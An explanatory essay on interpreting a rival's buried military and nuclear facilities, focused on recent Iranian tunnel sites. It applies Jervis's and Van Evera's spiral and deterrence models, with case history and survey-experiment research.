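# Fear or Aggression: Two Readings of a Rival That Buries Its Facilities

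## What does burying a facility do, and what are the two ways of reading it?

States often bury their most sensitive facilities, such as missile bases, command posts and uranium enrichment plants. A rival that sees the digging has to decide what it means, and international relations scholars have two standard models for interpreting it. In the first, the digging is a sign of aggressive aims, and the rival should respond firmly. In the second, the state is digging because it is afraid, and a firm response will make matters worse.

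A recent case is a tunnel complex under construction in a mountain near Behjatabad, in central Iran, halfway between the nuclear sites at Natanz and Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank that studies weapons programs through satellite images, published pictures of it in November 2026. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) describes at least four active tunnel entrances, several checkpoints and the beginnings of a security fence that will enclose about 19 square miles. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute thought the site could be a missile base, but said it was too early to tell. The institute that published the pictures had found no direct evidence of a nuclear purpose but would not rule one out, according to Israel National News' *Satellite images reveal mysterious facility in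 Iran*. Iran has not announced what the site is for.

### What burial changes

Hardening means protecting a site against attack with concrete, rock or distance, and burial is its strongest form. Burial does not require a mountain. At Taleghan 2, another Iranian site, builders covered arch-roofed structures with a concrete shell, with a layer of earth to follow. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) expected only one or two entrance portals to remain visible when the work was finished. Iran also reactivated an abandoned anti-aircraft battery there and built two more. These guns are an active defense, while the concrete and earth are a passive one because they protect the site without firing at attackers.

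The most obvious effect of burying a facility is that an attacker needs heavier bombs, and more of them, to destroy it. A bomb that would wreck a factory on the surface may do nothing to a hall deep in rock. Fordow, an enrichment plant that Iran built into a mountain, lies under more than eighty meters of rock. Cook reports that in June 2025 the United States struck Fordow and Natanz with fourteen GBU-57s, bunker-busting bombs that are among its most destructive non-nuclear weapons. A state without such bombs, or without aircraft that can carry them, is far less able to threaten a buried facility.

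When a facility is buried deeper, the attacker may have to settle for less than destroying it. Arab News' *Is Iran's Pickaxe Mountain beyond the reach of US bunker-busters?* reports that Behnam Ben Taleblu of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies has suggested striking the entrances of a very deep site to seal them, so that Iran would find it hard and expensive to get back in. The facility inside may survive, but the attacker gains time, and how much depends largely on how fast the owner can dig.

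Burial also hides the interior. Satellites photograph only the surface, so analysts have to work from roads, fences, tunnel mouths and heaps of excavated rock. Fakti's *Iran Builds New Huge Underground Facility Between Isfahan and Natanz* gives analysts' chronology for Behjatabad: cleared ground in early December 2025, a road by 11 January, signs of tunneling on 3 April, a pile of excavated material by 28 April, and a second tunnel area in June. This is a good record of the digging, but it contains almost nothing about what the facility is for.

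Even the layout of the underground space is partly guesswork. At Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, the ridge stands about 145 meters above one pair of entrances and 100 meters above the other. Homeland Security News Wire's *What to Know About Pickaxe Mountain* says the two pairs may not lead to the same facility. Such uncertainty can last for years. An older and smaller tunnel complex nearby has been public knowledge since 2007, but Iran still had not explained exactly what it was for when the Institute for Science and International Security published *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Tunnel Complex* in April 2025.

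Daphné Richemond-Barak, a scholar of underground warfare writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that buried facilities let their owners keep operating under attack and leave the attacker unsure what it has achieved. After the strikes of June 2025, accounts of the damage to Iran's nuclear sites ranged from "obliterated" to a delay of a few months. She notes that such assessments are very hard to make without physical inspection and not definitive even with it. An attacker who cannot confirm success has a reason to strike again, and a government whose plant really is in ruins will struggle to prove it.

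Burial does not show what is inside a facility, because granite protects a centrifuge hall, a missile store and a bomb shelter equally well. Richemond-Barak lists the United States, Israel, China and Russia among the states that have used deeply buried facilities for decades, so burial alone cannot identify one kind of government.

### Two models of how conflicts start

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, contrasted the two models in chapter 3 of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Stephen Van Evera restated the contrast in a short handout for his students, published by MIT OpenCourseWare as *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*. In both models, war results from a misperception. A government adopts a policy expecting the other side to behave better, but the other side behaves worse. The models differ on which policy has this effect.

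In the *spiral model*, the mistake is to punish. One state threatens or punishes another, hoping it will comply, but the other becomes angry or afraid and widens its aims or becomes more willing to fight for them. The first state decides that it was too gentle and punishes harder. A small quarrel can become a war this way, so under this model conciliation is the better policy, because concessions are safer than threats.

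In the *deterrence model*, the mistake is to make concessions. One state concedes in the hope of satisfying its rival, but the rival concludes that pressure worked and that more pressure will win more concessions. When the first state finally issues a threat, the rival may not believe it and may push far enough to start a war. The model therefore recommends standing firm, because it holds that threats are safer than concessions.

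Van Evera counts one misperception in the spiral model and two in the deterrence model: the appeaser wrongly expects gratitude, and the appeased state then wrongly expects the appeaser to keep backing down. The deterrence model requires a rival that wants gains and misjudges the resistance it will meet, but not one that wants war. Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis* gives Jervis's version of this idea, in which the great danger is an aggressor who believes that the states defending the existing order lack the means or the resolve to stop it.

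The usual illustrations come from the two world wars. Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024) illustrates the spiral model with the naval race before 1914: Germany built up its fleet to discourage Britain from acting against German interests, and Britain responded with more ships and closer ties to France. It illustrates the deterrence model with Munich in 1938, where Neville Chamberlain hoped that a compromise over the Sudetenland would satisfy Hitler but instead convinced him that Britain would not fight. Jervis did not treat either model as a general law. He held that explaining the world wars takes both, as the political scientist Paul Poast stresses in *To understand international politics, you need to "think about thinking"* (2021), a thread on Jervis's book.

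*Firmness* covers threats, sanctions and force meant to make a rival stop. *Reassurance* covers restraint, concessions and openness meant to lower a rival's fear. Van Evera calls these policies sticks and carrots. An *aggressive rival* wants more than its own security, such as territory or dominance over its neighbors, while a *fearful rival* wants only to be safe. These are pure types. A real government can want its neighbor's land and also be terrified of an air raid, and much of the difficulty in actual cases comes from such governments.

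### Fear without error

In a *security dilemma*, steps that make one state safer make another less safe, even if neither wants to attack. A tunnel that shelters missiles can create one, even though the tunnel itself is not a weapon. A neighbor that relied on being able to destroy those missiles can no longer do so, which makes it less safe whatever the digging state intended.

The security dilemma is similar to the spiral model, and people often confuse the two. Van Evera distinguishes them in *Three Types of Spirals*. In a conflict that comes purely from the security dilemma, a state knows that its measures threaten others and expects them to respond with hostility, but it goes ahead because it sees no other way to be safe. No state has misread another, and Van Evera calls this the spiral "as tragedy".

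His other spirals result from mistakes. A state may overestimate how readily others give in to threats, or it may injure an interest it did not know the other side had. He gives the American advance toward the Yalu River in 1950 as an example of the second mistake, because Washington did not realize that China considered it vital to keep American forces far from the river. Van Evera would rather reserve the name "spiral model" for conflicts driven by mistakes and call the tragic kind "security dilemma" conflicts.

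A state that buries its facilities because it fears being bombed may be right or wrong about its rivals' plans, and a government that wants to reassure it needs to know which. If the state is wrong, better information about those plans might persuade it to stop digging. If it is right, better information will only confirm its reasons for digging, but a change in the rivals' plans might help.

### Deterrence as a theory and as a policy

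The word "deterrence" is confusing here because it has two meanings. As a policy, deterrence means threatening harm to stop somebody from doing something. The deterrence model is the theory that conflict arises when an aggressive state mistakes concessions for weakness. Jervis wrote only of "deterrence", according to the MIT OpenCourseWare handout, and Van Evera added "model" because the ideas Jervis grouped under that name amount to a model.

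A government can practice deterrence without accepting the deterrence model. It might keep a force able to retaliate against a neighbor it believes is only frightened, while also trying to calm that neighbor. Deterrence theory in the broad sense includes few assumptions about how expansionist an adversary is or how it will respond to a concession, whereas the deterrence model includes definite assumptions about both.

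Threats also fail for reasons unrelated to whether the target is greedy or afraid. In *Deterrence and Perception* (1982/83), Jervis observes that deterrence can fail when the two sides disagree about how much harm the threatening state can do, how likely it is to do it, or even what counts as harm. His example of the last is Br'er Rabbit, the folk-tale hero who begs his captor not to throw him into the brier patch, where he actually wants to go.

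Burying a facility reduces the damage that bombing can do to it, or at least the damage its owner expects. So if a government threatens to bomb a site and its rival keeps digging, the rival may simply think the bombs will not reach. The continued digging does not show that the threat hardened a frightened rival's resolve, or that the rival is bent on aggression.

### Why the digging does not settle the matter

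Each model gives a reading of a single act, such as burying a facility. On the *deterrence reading*, a state digs because it means to do something that others would stop if they could, and the right response is firmness. On the *spiral reading*, it digs because others have threatened or attacked it, and more threats will give it more reason to dig.

Both aggressive and fearful states have reason to bury a facility. An aggressive state working toward a weapon has to keep others from destroying the work before it is finished. A fearful state that expects an air raid has to protect whatever it values, which may include a weapon if it thinks a weapon would keep it safe. The two projects could look identical in satellite images.

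Iran began clearing ground at Behjatabad about six months after Israel and the United States attacked its main nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the work continued through the war of 2026. El Español's *Nuevas imágenes satelitales revelan un faraónico complejo subterráneo en Irán* (2026) places the site among Tehran's efforts to disperse its military facilities and protect them against future American and Israeli operations. That is very likely correct, but it explains only why Iran wants the contents to survive, not what Iran would do with them. A government planning to use the contents against its neighbors would be just as anxious to protect them.

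Van Evera allows for cases in which either firmness or reassurance would work and cases in which neither would. In those cases, choosing the wrong reply only wastes effort. Often, though, one reply works and the other makes things worse. Threatening a fearful rival increases the fear that led it to dig, and the threatening government then sees the new tunnels as proof that it was right to threaten. Offering restraint to an aggressive rival gives it months to finish undisturbed and the impression that pressure works.

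According to Good Authority, Jervis argued that which model is right depends on the other side's intentions, which the same explainer concedes are difficult and perhaps impossible to know. The problem is not unique to Iran. Disputes about the Soviet Union's nature and intentions were part of the debate over whether threats deter or provoke, which Jervis revisited in 1989 in *Le débat théorique sur les notions de dissuasion et de sécurité*. Burying a facility makes intentions harder to judge because it hides contents that might have helped another government work out what the builder wants.

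## Why would a tunnel show that a rival has aggressive aims?

The deterrence reading infers a government's intentions from its spending. In *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (2009), an article on how military staffs judge an adversary's intent, Schaub asks why anyone would invest in a capability without planning to use it. Applied to a tunnel, the inference has four steps, and each needs a premise.

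1. *Burying a facility is costly.* The premise is that the government had a cheaper option, such as building on the surface. If it already owned an empty mine, using it would reveal little.
2. *A government pays that cost only where it expects an attack.* The premise is that protection is the only thing it gains by digging.
3. *It expects an attack because it plans something that others would attack to stop.* The premise is that only governments with such plans have reason to expect an attack.
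4. *So the tunnel reveals the plan, and the plan is aggressive.* The premise is that nobody would plan such a thing merely to be safe.

The first step usually holds for a large site in solid rock. The second is a little weaker, because leaders sometimes act for an audience at home. Schaub describes a school of analysis that explains foreign policy this way, and an army engineering corps could favor tunnels because it wants a bigger budget. Still, the most likely reason for building a very deep site is that leaders expect an attack. Most of the argument's problems are in steps three and four.

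### Why the reading calls for firmness

If the rival is aggressive, waiting is dangerous partly because of how the rival will interpret it. Van Evera writes in the MIT OpenCourseWare handout that an aggressor usually knows it is one and assumes that others know it too. If nobody objects to the digging, the aggressor concludes that its opponents have seen what it is doing and lack the will to stop it. Schaub gives an example from 1990, when the American ambassador in Baghdad failed to convey to Saddam Hussein that the United States would defend Kuwait by force if necessary, and Saddam invaded the following month.

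Waiting also gives the rival more time to dig. Each month can put more of the program out of reach, so an attack that would work this spring may fail next spring, even if the rival draws no conclusions about anyone's resolve.

The physical argument has better support than the psychological one. Engineers can estimate how much rock a bomb will penetrate, but in *Deterrence and Perception* Jervis concedes that scholars know very little about how states acquire reputations for resolve. When the United States tried to rescue its hostages in Iran in 1980, supporters of the raid argued that using force would make American threats more credible elsewhere. Jervis found little evidence that it did.

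The physical argument leads to what is often called a closing window, a chance to stop the rival by force that exists now but will disappear. A *preventive strike*, an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability later, therefore has to come soon or not at all. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, says a country is especially likely to strike when it believes that it can win now, that diplomacy has little chance and that its military position will get worse. A rival's tunnel can easily create the last of these beliefs. Jervis adds that the beliefs may reinforce one another. Leaders who see no diplomatic solution and expect the military balance to worsen may exaggerate their chances of winning now, because otherwise they would have to admit that the problem has no solution.

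### Barak's "zone of immunity"

Ehud Barak, then Israel's defense minister, made the best-known closing-window argument about Iran in 2011 and 2012. In a November 2011 interview on CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS*, he said that in "probably three quarters" of a year, nobody could do anything practical about Iran's nuclear program. He said Iran was entering a "zone of immunity" by adding redundancy and spreading the work over more sites. His deadline was for the last useful attack, which could come years before Iran had its first weapon.

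Governments that worry about nuclear programs usually watch for *breakout*, a dash from a permitted or ambiguous capability to a weapon before others can stop it. Barak's argument placed the critical moment earlier, when Iran became able to enrich uranium in a place that no strike could reach. In a February 2012 New York Times story, republished by Truthout as *US and Israel Split on Speed of Iran Threat*, an American official summarized the Israeli view that after this point it made no difference whether the weapon took six months or five years.

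That left Israel very little time in which to attack. It was supposed to give sanctions and diplomacy a fair trial first, but strike before Iran became immune to attack. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, spoke of a very thin line between "too early to attack and too late to attack", according to The Washington Institute.

American officials disputed the deadline on several grounds, one of which was that the United States had bigger bombs. *Restraining an Ally* (2018), a study of the dispute based partly on interviews with former officials, reports that Defense Secretary Leon Panetta told Barak that Israel could give Iran only "a black eye", while the United States could deliver "the knockout punch" and destroy Fordow. On this view, Israel was running out of time to strike effectively, but the United States could wait much longer.

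Barack Obama's threshold was the act of building a weapon, whereas Israel's was a protected ability to build one quickly. Iran was moving enrichment underground in January 2012, but Panetta said that month that it was not building a weapon, as Common Dreams' *Panetta* (2012) reported.

Finally, the Americans regarded an enrichment hall as only one part of what Iran would need to build a weapon. One official told the Times that "zone of immunity" was an "ill-defined term", and another said the United States could slow Iran without attacking the hall, by cutting off its oil revenue, attacking the plants that supplied centrifuge parts or hitting the installations where Iran would turn the fuel into a weapon. General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought an Israeli attack would delay Iran by "probably" a couple of years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's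 *US military officials urge caution on attacking Iran*.

Barak answered by telling Obama that no leader could commit himself to what he would do in a year or two, and that "we can't be sure our friend will show up." If Israel let its own chance pass, its safety would depend on a later American government, which would decide with American interests in mind. Panetta himself later wrote that this was a lot of trust to place in an ally, even a close one.

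The deadline of three quarters of a year from November 2011 passed in August 2012, and Israel did not attack. On 14 August, Panetta still saw room to negotiate, according to *Part II*, a collection of official statements from the United States Institute of Peace. Israeli officials had set an earlier deadline near the end of the Bush administration, when they warned that Iran was approaching a "point of no return", a phrase that the Times story also called ill-defined.

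The claim that nobody would be able to act was wrong, since American aircraft bombed Fordow in 2025. Barak was closer to right about Israel acting alone. *Three Things Will Determine Iran's Nuclear Future*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis written during the 2025 war, reported a belief that Israel would need American help or repeated strikes to destroy the plant, and warned that neither would guarantee success.

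Barak may have believed his "three quarters" deadline, but he also had a political reason to give it. *Restraining an Ally* argues that he and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu deliberately created a war scare to get harsher sanctions and a firmer American threat against Iran. Tamir Pardo, who ran the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, later said he had always doubted whether they meant to attack.

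To show what Iran wanted, Barak cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, rather than the tunnels. The agency's report that month left "no other possible or conceivable explanation" than a determination to get nuclear weapons. He cited its findings again in an interview with TIME (2012) the following July. He used the hardening of the sites to argue that there was a deadline for acting. This argument is better than the four steps because it does not infer a motive from the digging. However, it also means that the digging made the matter more urgent without making Iran's guilt any more certain, and it is easy to confuse urgency with certainty in a crisis.

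### Why concessions fail against an aggressive rival

The deterrence model's standard example is the Munich agreement of September 1938, in which Britain and France let Germany annex the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. Within six months Hitler had occupied the rest of the Czech lands, and in September 1939 he invaded Poland. According to the model, he took British and French warnings less seriously after Munich. Jervis notes in *Deterrence and Perception* that even when Hitler expected the two countries to fight for Poland, he doubted that they would keep fighting after Poland's defeat.

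Van Evera gives another reason to refuse concessions, which applies whatever the rival thinks of its opponents' courage. Some concessions are cumulative, meaning they make the rival strong enough to take things it could not have taken before. The Sudetenland was one, because it contained Czechoslovakia's border fortifications. Giving the rival time to dig is another, because its opponents cannot take that time back.

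Barak had a similar worry about the negotiations with Iran. Speaking on CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2012) in April, he said he could accept a deal if Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20 percent, sent nearly all of its enriched uranium abroad, closed Fordow and accepted tight inspections. If the other powers settled for an end to 20 percent enrichment alone, he thought, Iran would escape sanctions by giving up little and continue its military program a little more slowly.

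Munich supports the closing-window argument far more than it supports the idea that threats keep the peace. Jervis thinks that the appeasers misread Hitler completely, but also that their critics failed to see that he could not be stopped without a war. If Britain and France had understood him, they would have fought much earlier, while the balance favored them. If the state behind a tunnel is like Germany in 1938, warnings and sanctions will probably not stop the digging, and anyone who invokes Munich should admit that they may be arguing for an attack.

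Van Evera also makes an exception for aggressors who do not know they are aggressors. Some governments forget each act of aggression as soon as they commit it, and they see firmness as an unprovoked insult. He thinks appeasement may be safer with them.

### Testing the third and fourth steps

The third step fails if a government with no threatening plan also expects an attack. Its neighbors may want its territory or a different regime, or they may be wrong about what it is doing. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over stockpiles of weapons that Iraq did not have. A government can be attacked because it is suspected of a plan, so an innocent government that knows it is under suspicion has a good reason to dig.

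Defenders of the deterrence reading can reply that Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites because of what Iran was doing there, so Iran's fear of another attack still stems from its program. This is a fair point about Iran, but in making it they concede that the program, rather than the tunnel, reveals Iran's plan.

The fourth step fails if a government wants something dangerous for a defensive reason, as when a fearful rival wants a nuclear weapon to prevent an invasion. Schaub makes the related point that capabilities in general give some indication of the direction of a government's intentions, but not of when it would use them.

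The best reply is that a tunnel is rarely the only evidence. Suppose a government hides a plant, runs it in a way that makes no sense for a civilian business, and refuses to let inspectors in. Each fact might have an innocent explanation, but the defender will say that a single aggressive plan explains them all. Iran fits much of this description. It built Fordow in secret, until Obama disclosed the plant in 2009. It later enriched uranium there to 60 percent, well beyond what civilian uses require, according to CSIS. In June 2025 the IAEA found Iran in breach of its obligations, and the agency's concerns included unexplained traces of uranium at undeclared sites.

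This reply is strong, but the clues are not independent. A government that fears air raids has reason to hide a plant from potential attackers. It may also refuse inspections for fear that the inspectors' reports will help someone choose targets. So secrecy and refused inspections partly duplicate the evidence from the tunnel.

Fear of bombing gives a government no reason to enrich uranium past the point where its reactors can use it, unless it wants a weapon or at least the option of one. Such enrichment is the clue that should worry a rival most, but it doesn't show whether Iran had decided to build a bomb or was *nuclear hedging*, which means keeping the ability to build one without deciding to. CSIS finds ample evidence that Iran worked on weapons technology until 2003, and much less certainty about what it did afterward. None of this shows whether Iran wanted a bomb to dominate its neighbors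 or to keep them out.

If refusing inspections counts in favor of the deterrence reading, then accepting them has to count against it. The strongest evidence against it would be that the government let inspectors into the tunnel, allowed them to return without notice, and turned out to have what it said it had. Digging just as deep for hospitals and ordinary barracks, which nobody would attack to prevent, would also count against the reading, because it would suggest that the government expected a war in general and was not protecting one particular project.

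A rival's response to concessions is another test of whether its aims are aggressive. The deterrence model predicts that an aggressive government will accept concessions and press for more. The 2015 nuclear deal barred Iran from enriching at Fordow, and Iran resumed enrichment there only after the United States had withdrawn from the agreement. This is some evidence against the deterrence reading, although its defenders can reply that years of sanctions produced the deal, which would mean that firmness worked. Iran faced heavy pressure and an offer of relief at the same time, so the episode cannot show which of them mattered.

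A government that already believes its rival is aggressive may also miss evidence to the contrary. Jervis observes that states tend to see threatening motives in actions that a disinterested observer would call at least partly cooperative. He cites how John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, viewed Nikita Khrushchev's arms cuts in the mid-1950s. Governments that read tunnels as signs of aggression would benefit from deciding in advance what kind of access would change their minds.

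## Why would a frightened state dig, and why would threats make it dig more?

The spiral reading is easier to follow in an invented example, because historians disagree about what the states in real cases wanted. Upland is a mountainous country that keeps a few dozen missiles in sheds at an air base. Lowland, its richer neighbor, has a larger army and a much better air force. Neither wants to attack the other.

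### One turn of the spiral

Lowland's ministers worry that Upland's missiles can reach their capital, so they threaten to bomb the missile base if Upland ever prepares to fire. They consider this defensive, because Upland can avoid being bombed by doing nothing. Upland's ministers bought the missiles to deter Lowland's army from invading. They now hear that Lowland has a plan to destroy the missiles, and they know it could probably do so in a morning.

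Moving the missiles into a mountain looks like Upland's mildest choice. Scrapping them would leave it unable to respond to an invasion, and keeping them ready to fire at the first sign of aircraft might let a false alarm start a war. The tunnel would stay inside Upland's borders, so its ministers do not expect anyone to feel threatened by it.

Lowland never meant to bomb the base without cause, but its crisis plans relied on being able to. Its ministers know that they would attack only in an emergency that Upland caused. They wonder why Upland is spending so much to guard against an attack it could easily avoid, and they suspect that it is planning the emergency. Upland's ministers find Lowland's complaints just as suspicious, because the tunnel only obstructs a country that wants to bomb what is inside.

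Lowland gives Upland six months to stop digging and admit inspectors, and it orders heavier bombs. Lowland's ministers think the first warning failed because it was too mild. They still see themselves as defending their country, since they are only trying to keep an ability they have always had.

Upland's ministers had been arguing about whether Lowland would really attack, and the deadline convinces the doubters. They refuse the inspectors, whose reports might tell Lowland where to aim, and order the engineers to dig deeper. Then somebody points out that Lowland may be able to buy bigger bombs faster than Upland can dig, and proposes building a nuclear weapon. If the ministers agree, Lowland will have helped create a much worse danger than the one it started with. Opponents of preventive strikes often make this argument about Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor.

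I started the story with Lowland's threat, but a historian from Lowland would probably start with Upland's purchase of the missiles, and one from Upland with the size of Lowland's army. Governments in a real dispute also disagree about where the story starts, which lets each describe everything it does as a response to the other.

The spiral does not have to continue. Once the missiles are safe inside the mountain, Upland no longer needs to fire them at the first warning, and its ministers may feel secure enough to stop digging. Lowland might even see that the tunnel has made an accidental war less likely. But Lowland would first have to accept that it can no longer destroy the missiles, which would be hard for a government that has relied on that ability for years.

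### How much of this is a mistake?

Some of the digging and arming would happen even if neither government made a mistake. Suppose both know that neither wants to attack today. Upland's ministers still cannot know who will govern Lowland in ten years. If they put the chance of an attack in that time at one in twenty, a tunnel may be worth its price, because a successful attack would do so much damage. Lowland's ministers can make a similar calculation about a future Upland government and order the heavier bombs.

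Ten peaceful years would not prove either estimate wrong. As Jervis notes of probability judgments in general, a leader who thinks another country is *probably* aggressive may have judged the evidence well even if the country turns out not to be. The structural cause of the spiral is the security dilemma, which needs only two governments that cannot be sure of each other's future conduct and cannot protect themselves without making each other less secure.

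The psychological cause is a mistake Lowland's ministers made when they heard about the tunnel. They knew they meant no harm and assumed Upland knew it too. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis says that leaders know other governments' intentions are hard to read but generally believe their own are clear, especially when they have no wish to expand. As a result, they rarely try to see their actions as an adversary would. Once the ministers assumed that Upland knew it was safe, they could no longer explain the tunnel by fear, and malice seemed the obvious alternative.

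Another habit makes the mistake worse. According to Jervis, when a state does something unexpected and unwelcome, leaders usually conclude that they misread its motives rather than its situation. He thought it worth investigating whether they more often misread the situation. The threat a digging state faces is a large part of its situation, and the government making that threat is badly placed to notice this.

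Leaders can misjudge how they look even to friendly governments. *Deterrence and Perception* recounts that during a dispute with Japan in 1907 and 1908, President Theodore Roosevelt tried to make the situation look tense, expecting Britain to help him by restraining the Japanese. British officials decided that Washington needed a warning more than Tokyo did, and Britain became less willing to help. Jervis thought every government should have an office for reconstructing how others see the world, though he did not claim its work would be easy.

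### Van Evera's three types of spiral

The tragic spiral, one of Van Evera's three types, involves no mistake, and his handout gives no solution for it. Telling Lowland's ministers that Upland is afraid would not help much if they already knew. Somebody would have to change the circumstances, for instance by finding a way to protect the missiles without leaving Lowland more exposed.

His other two types are blunders, and he proposes a remedy for each. One is the false belief that threats make others comply. Van Evera attributes it to Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany, the Japanese wartime leader Hideki Tojo and the American general Curtis LeMay, among others. People who believe this expect states to *bandwagon*, or side with whoever is strongest, when states more often *balance*, or resist. Van Evera's remedy is for governments to learn how much more common balancing is.

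Jervis agrees that leading powers often underestimate how strongly others will resist. He also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union suffered little from retreats that each had expected to be damaging and dangerous. But he allows that countries sometimes side with a rising power, especially small countries that can do little to stop it. So threats might work against a weak state that has no good way to protect itself, but fail against one with the mountains and competent engineers it needs to bury its facilities.

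The other blunder Van Evera describes is injuring a rival's interest without knowing it. A government may not realize that it is a threat, and so may not see why others need protection from it. It may have taught its citizens a whitewashed history, so that they don't know what grievances their country has caused. Or it may fail to look at things from the other side. Wilhelm II made this blunder too. He did not understand that Britain considered it vital to stop any one state from dominating the European continent. Van Evera recommends that governments be honest about their past conduct and study how others see their interests.

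A government that overestimates how well its threats work still knows that it is making them. It expects the rival to give in, so it could notice when the rival does not. A government that does not know it has done any harm has no such prediction to check, so it sees the tunnel as unprovoked hostility. I expect this second kind of spiral to be harder for the government to stop, because it has no reason to review a policy that it does not connect with the digging.

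Van Evera says something similar about contempt. A government may bully its rival because it thinks the rival is cowardly. Since the government knows it is bullying, it can see from the rival's resistance that it misjudged the rival, and the spiral develops more slowly or not at all. He adds that such contempt can come from earlier appeasement, which is where the spiral and deterrence models overlap.

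### What survey experiments have found

Historical cases can illustrate these mistakes but are poor evidence of how common the mistakes are. Some political scientists have therefore looked for them in survey experiments, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a question and compare the answers.

For *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), the political scientists Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran a survey experiment in both China and the United States, so that each public was judging the other. They tested whether ordinary people think as the security dilemma requires, seeing their own country's actions as defensive and failing to realize how the other side perceives them. They found evidence of this in both countries, especially among the Chinese respondents.

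They also tested a common proposal for reducing the problem, asking people to consider the other side's perspective. This significantly changed the policies respondents preferred, but often toward escalation rather than cooperation. The effect depended on what people already believed. Someone who thinks the other country is hostile may, when asked to take its perspective, imagine its hostile plans in more detail.

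This result challenges Jervis and Van Evera, who both want governments to consider how their rivals see them. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a review of behavioral research on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also warns that perspective-taking carries risks. But I don't think the result refutes Jervis and Van Evera's advice. A survey respondent who spends a few minutes imagining how Beijing or Washington feels has learned nothing new about either. The office Jervis had in mind would have evidence, such as what the rival's officials say to each other, and could find that its first guess was wrong.

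The closest thing to a retest is a later study of the same two publics. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel survey experiments in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four things that scholars expect to soften the security dilemma:

- how easily one can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones
- economic ties between the two countries
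- nuclear weapons
- the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's

None of these prompts easily reduced the respondents' sense of threat. The prompt about offensive and defensive weapons is the most relevant to burial, because Upland's ministers were counting on Lowland to see that a tunnel is defensive. If Lowland reacts as the American and Chinese respondents did, pointing this out may not calm it. Still, a survey prompt is a very mild treatment, and the experiment did not test the effect of several years of visible restraint.

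Restraint has problems too. In theory, a government can persuade skeptics with a *costly signal*, an action it would be unlikely to take if it were insincere, such as giving up equipment it would need for an attack. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) tested this in *The Price of Peace* with two survey experiments on the American public's view of Iran, with which the United States had concluded a nuclear deal in 2015. Reassuring signals drove opinions further apart, because the people most willing to change their minds in response were the ones who needed reassurance least. If officials react the same way, an Iranian concession will do the least to persuade the Americans most inclined to bomb Iran.

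People may also need much less evidence to believe in hostility than in goodwill. In an experiment described in *Quick on the Draw*, a paper on American perceptions, respondents found it a believable sign of aggression when another country mobilized a small part of its army, but did not find it conciliatory when the country withdrew even a large part. A bias like this would keep a spiral going even between governments that made as many gestures of restraint as threats, since each would mostly notice the threats.

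These experiments sampled members of the public, not the leaders who decide whether to dig tunnels or bomb them. Leaders have more experience, better information and advisers to argue with, but these advantages may matter less than one would hope. In a 2022 article, Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results, each pair testing the same treatment on political elites and on the public, and concluded that political scientists overstate how much the two differ. Advisers may not help much either. In another experiment, he and his colleagues found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when new information came in.

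In *Shooting from the Hip*, Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that people who think quickly and intuitively tend toward the deterrence model, while those who analyze carefully tend toward diplomacy. They support this with four studies, including an experiment that put people under time pressure and an analysis of texts by American foreign policy officials during the Cold War. If they are right, a deadline like the one Lowland set may encourage everyone who has to meet it to reason by the deterrence model, as Lowland did when it set the deadline.

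Strength may not make a government calmer, either. *The Damocles Delusion* reports that American and Chinese respondents who imagined leading a powerful state saw a neighbor acquiring nuclear weapons as more threatening. In American diplomatic records from the Cold War, officials' sense of American power also correlated with a greater sense of threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. This is only a correlation, but together with the experiment it suggests why a country with a far better air force might be so alarmed by a rival's tunnel.

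### Does the spiral model excuse aggressors?

Critics of the spiral model say it excuses aggressors. Almost any government can claim to be afraid, and most aggressors do. If a tunnel, a refused inspection and a secret weapons program can all be signs of fear, it is hard to say what would lead a believer in the model to call a government aggressive. The critics' main example is the 1930s, when Britain and France tried conciliation at Munich and Hitler went on to take more. They argue that neither excessive threats from Britain and France nor a mistaken belief that the two countries had aggressive intentions led him to expand.

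Jervis accepted that the spiral model does not explain Hitler, and replied that the right model depends on what the rival wants. In his 1988 article, he says that leaders have stumbled into war both by overestimating other states' hostility and by underestimating it. This answers critics who think the spiral model is supposed to cover every conflict. It does little to help a government interpret a particular tunnel, because the government is still trying to learn the rival's intentions.

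Jervis thinks it might be impossible to determine a state's intentions even afterward, with all the relevant records open. Before the First World War, two British officials, Eyre Crowe and Thomas Sanderson, wrote opposing assessments of what Germany wanted, and Jervis says we still cannot be sure whether the answer that guided British policy was correct. Even people who judge intentions correctly may not have a method that others could copy. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, recognized soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as possible to overturn the existing order. Jervis thinks Vansittart's picture of Hitler was accurate, but sees no clear sign that he had better evidence or reasoning than the people who disagreed with him.

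Jervis also thought that a frightened state could be dangerous, while the charge of making excuses assumes it is harmless. He argues that governments are much more likely to go to war because they fear the consequences of not fighting than because victory attracts them. Austria and Germany attacked in 1914 largely because they believed events were moving against them. A government can therefore accept the spiral reading of a tunnel and still worry seriously about what is inside it.

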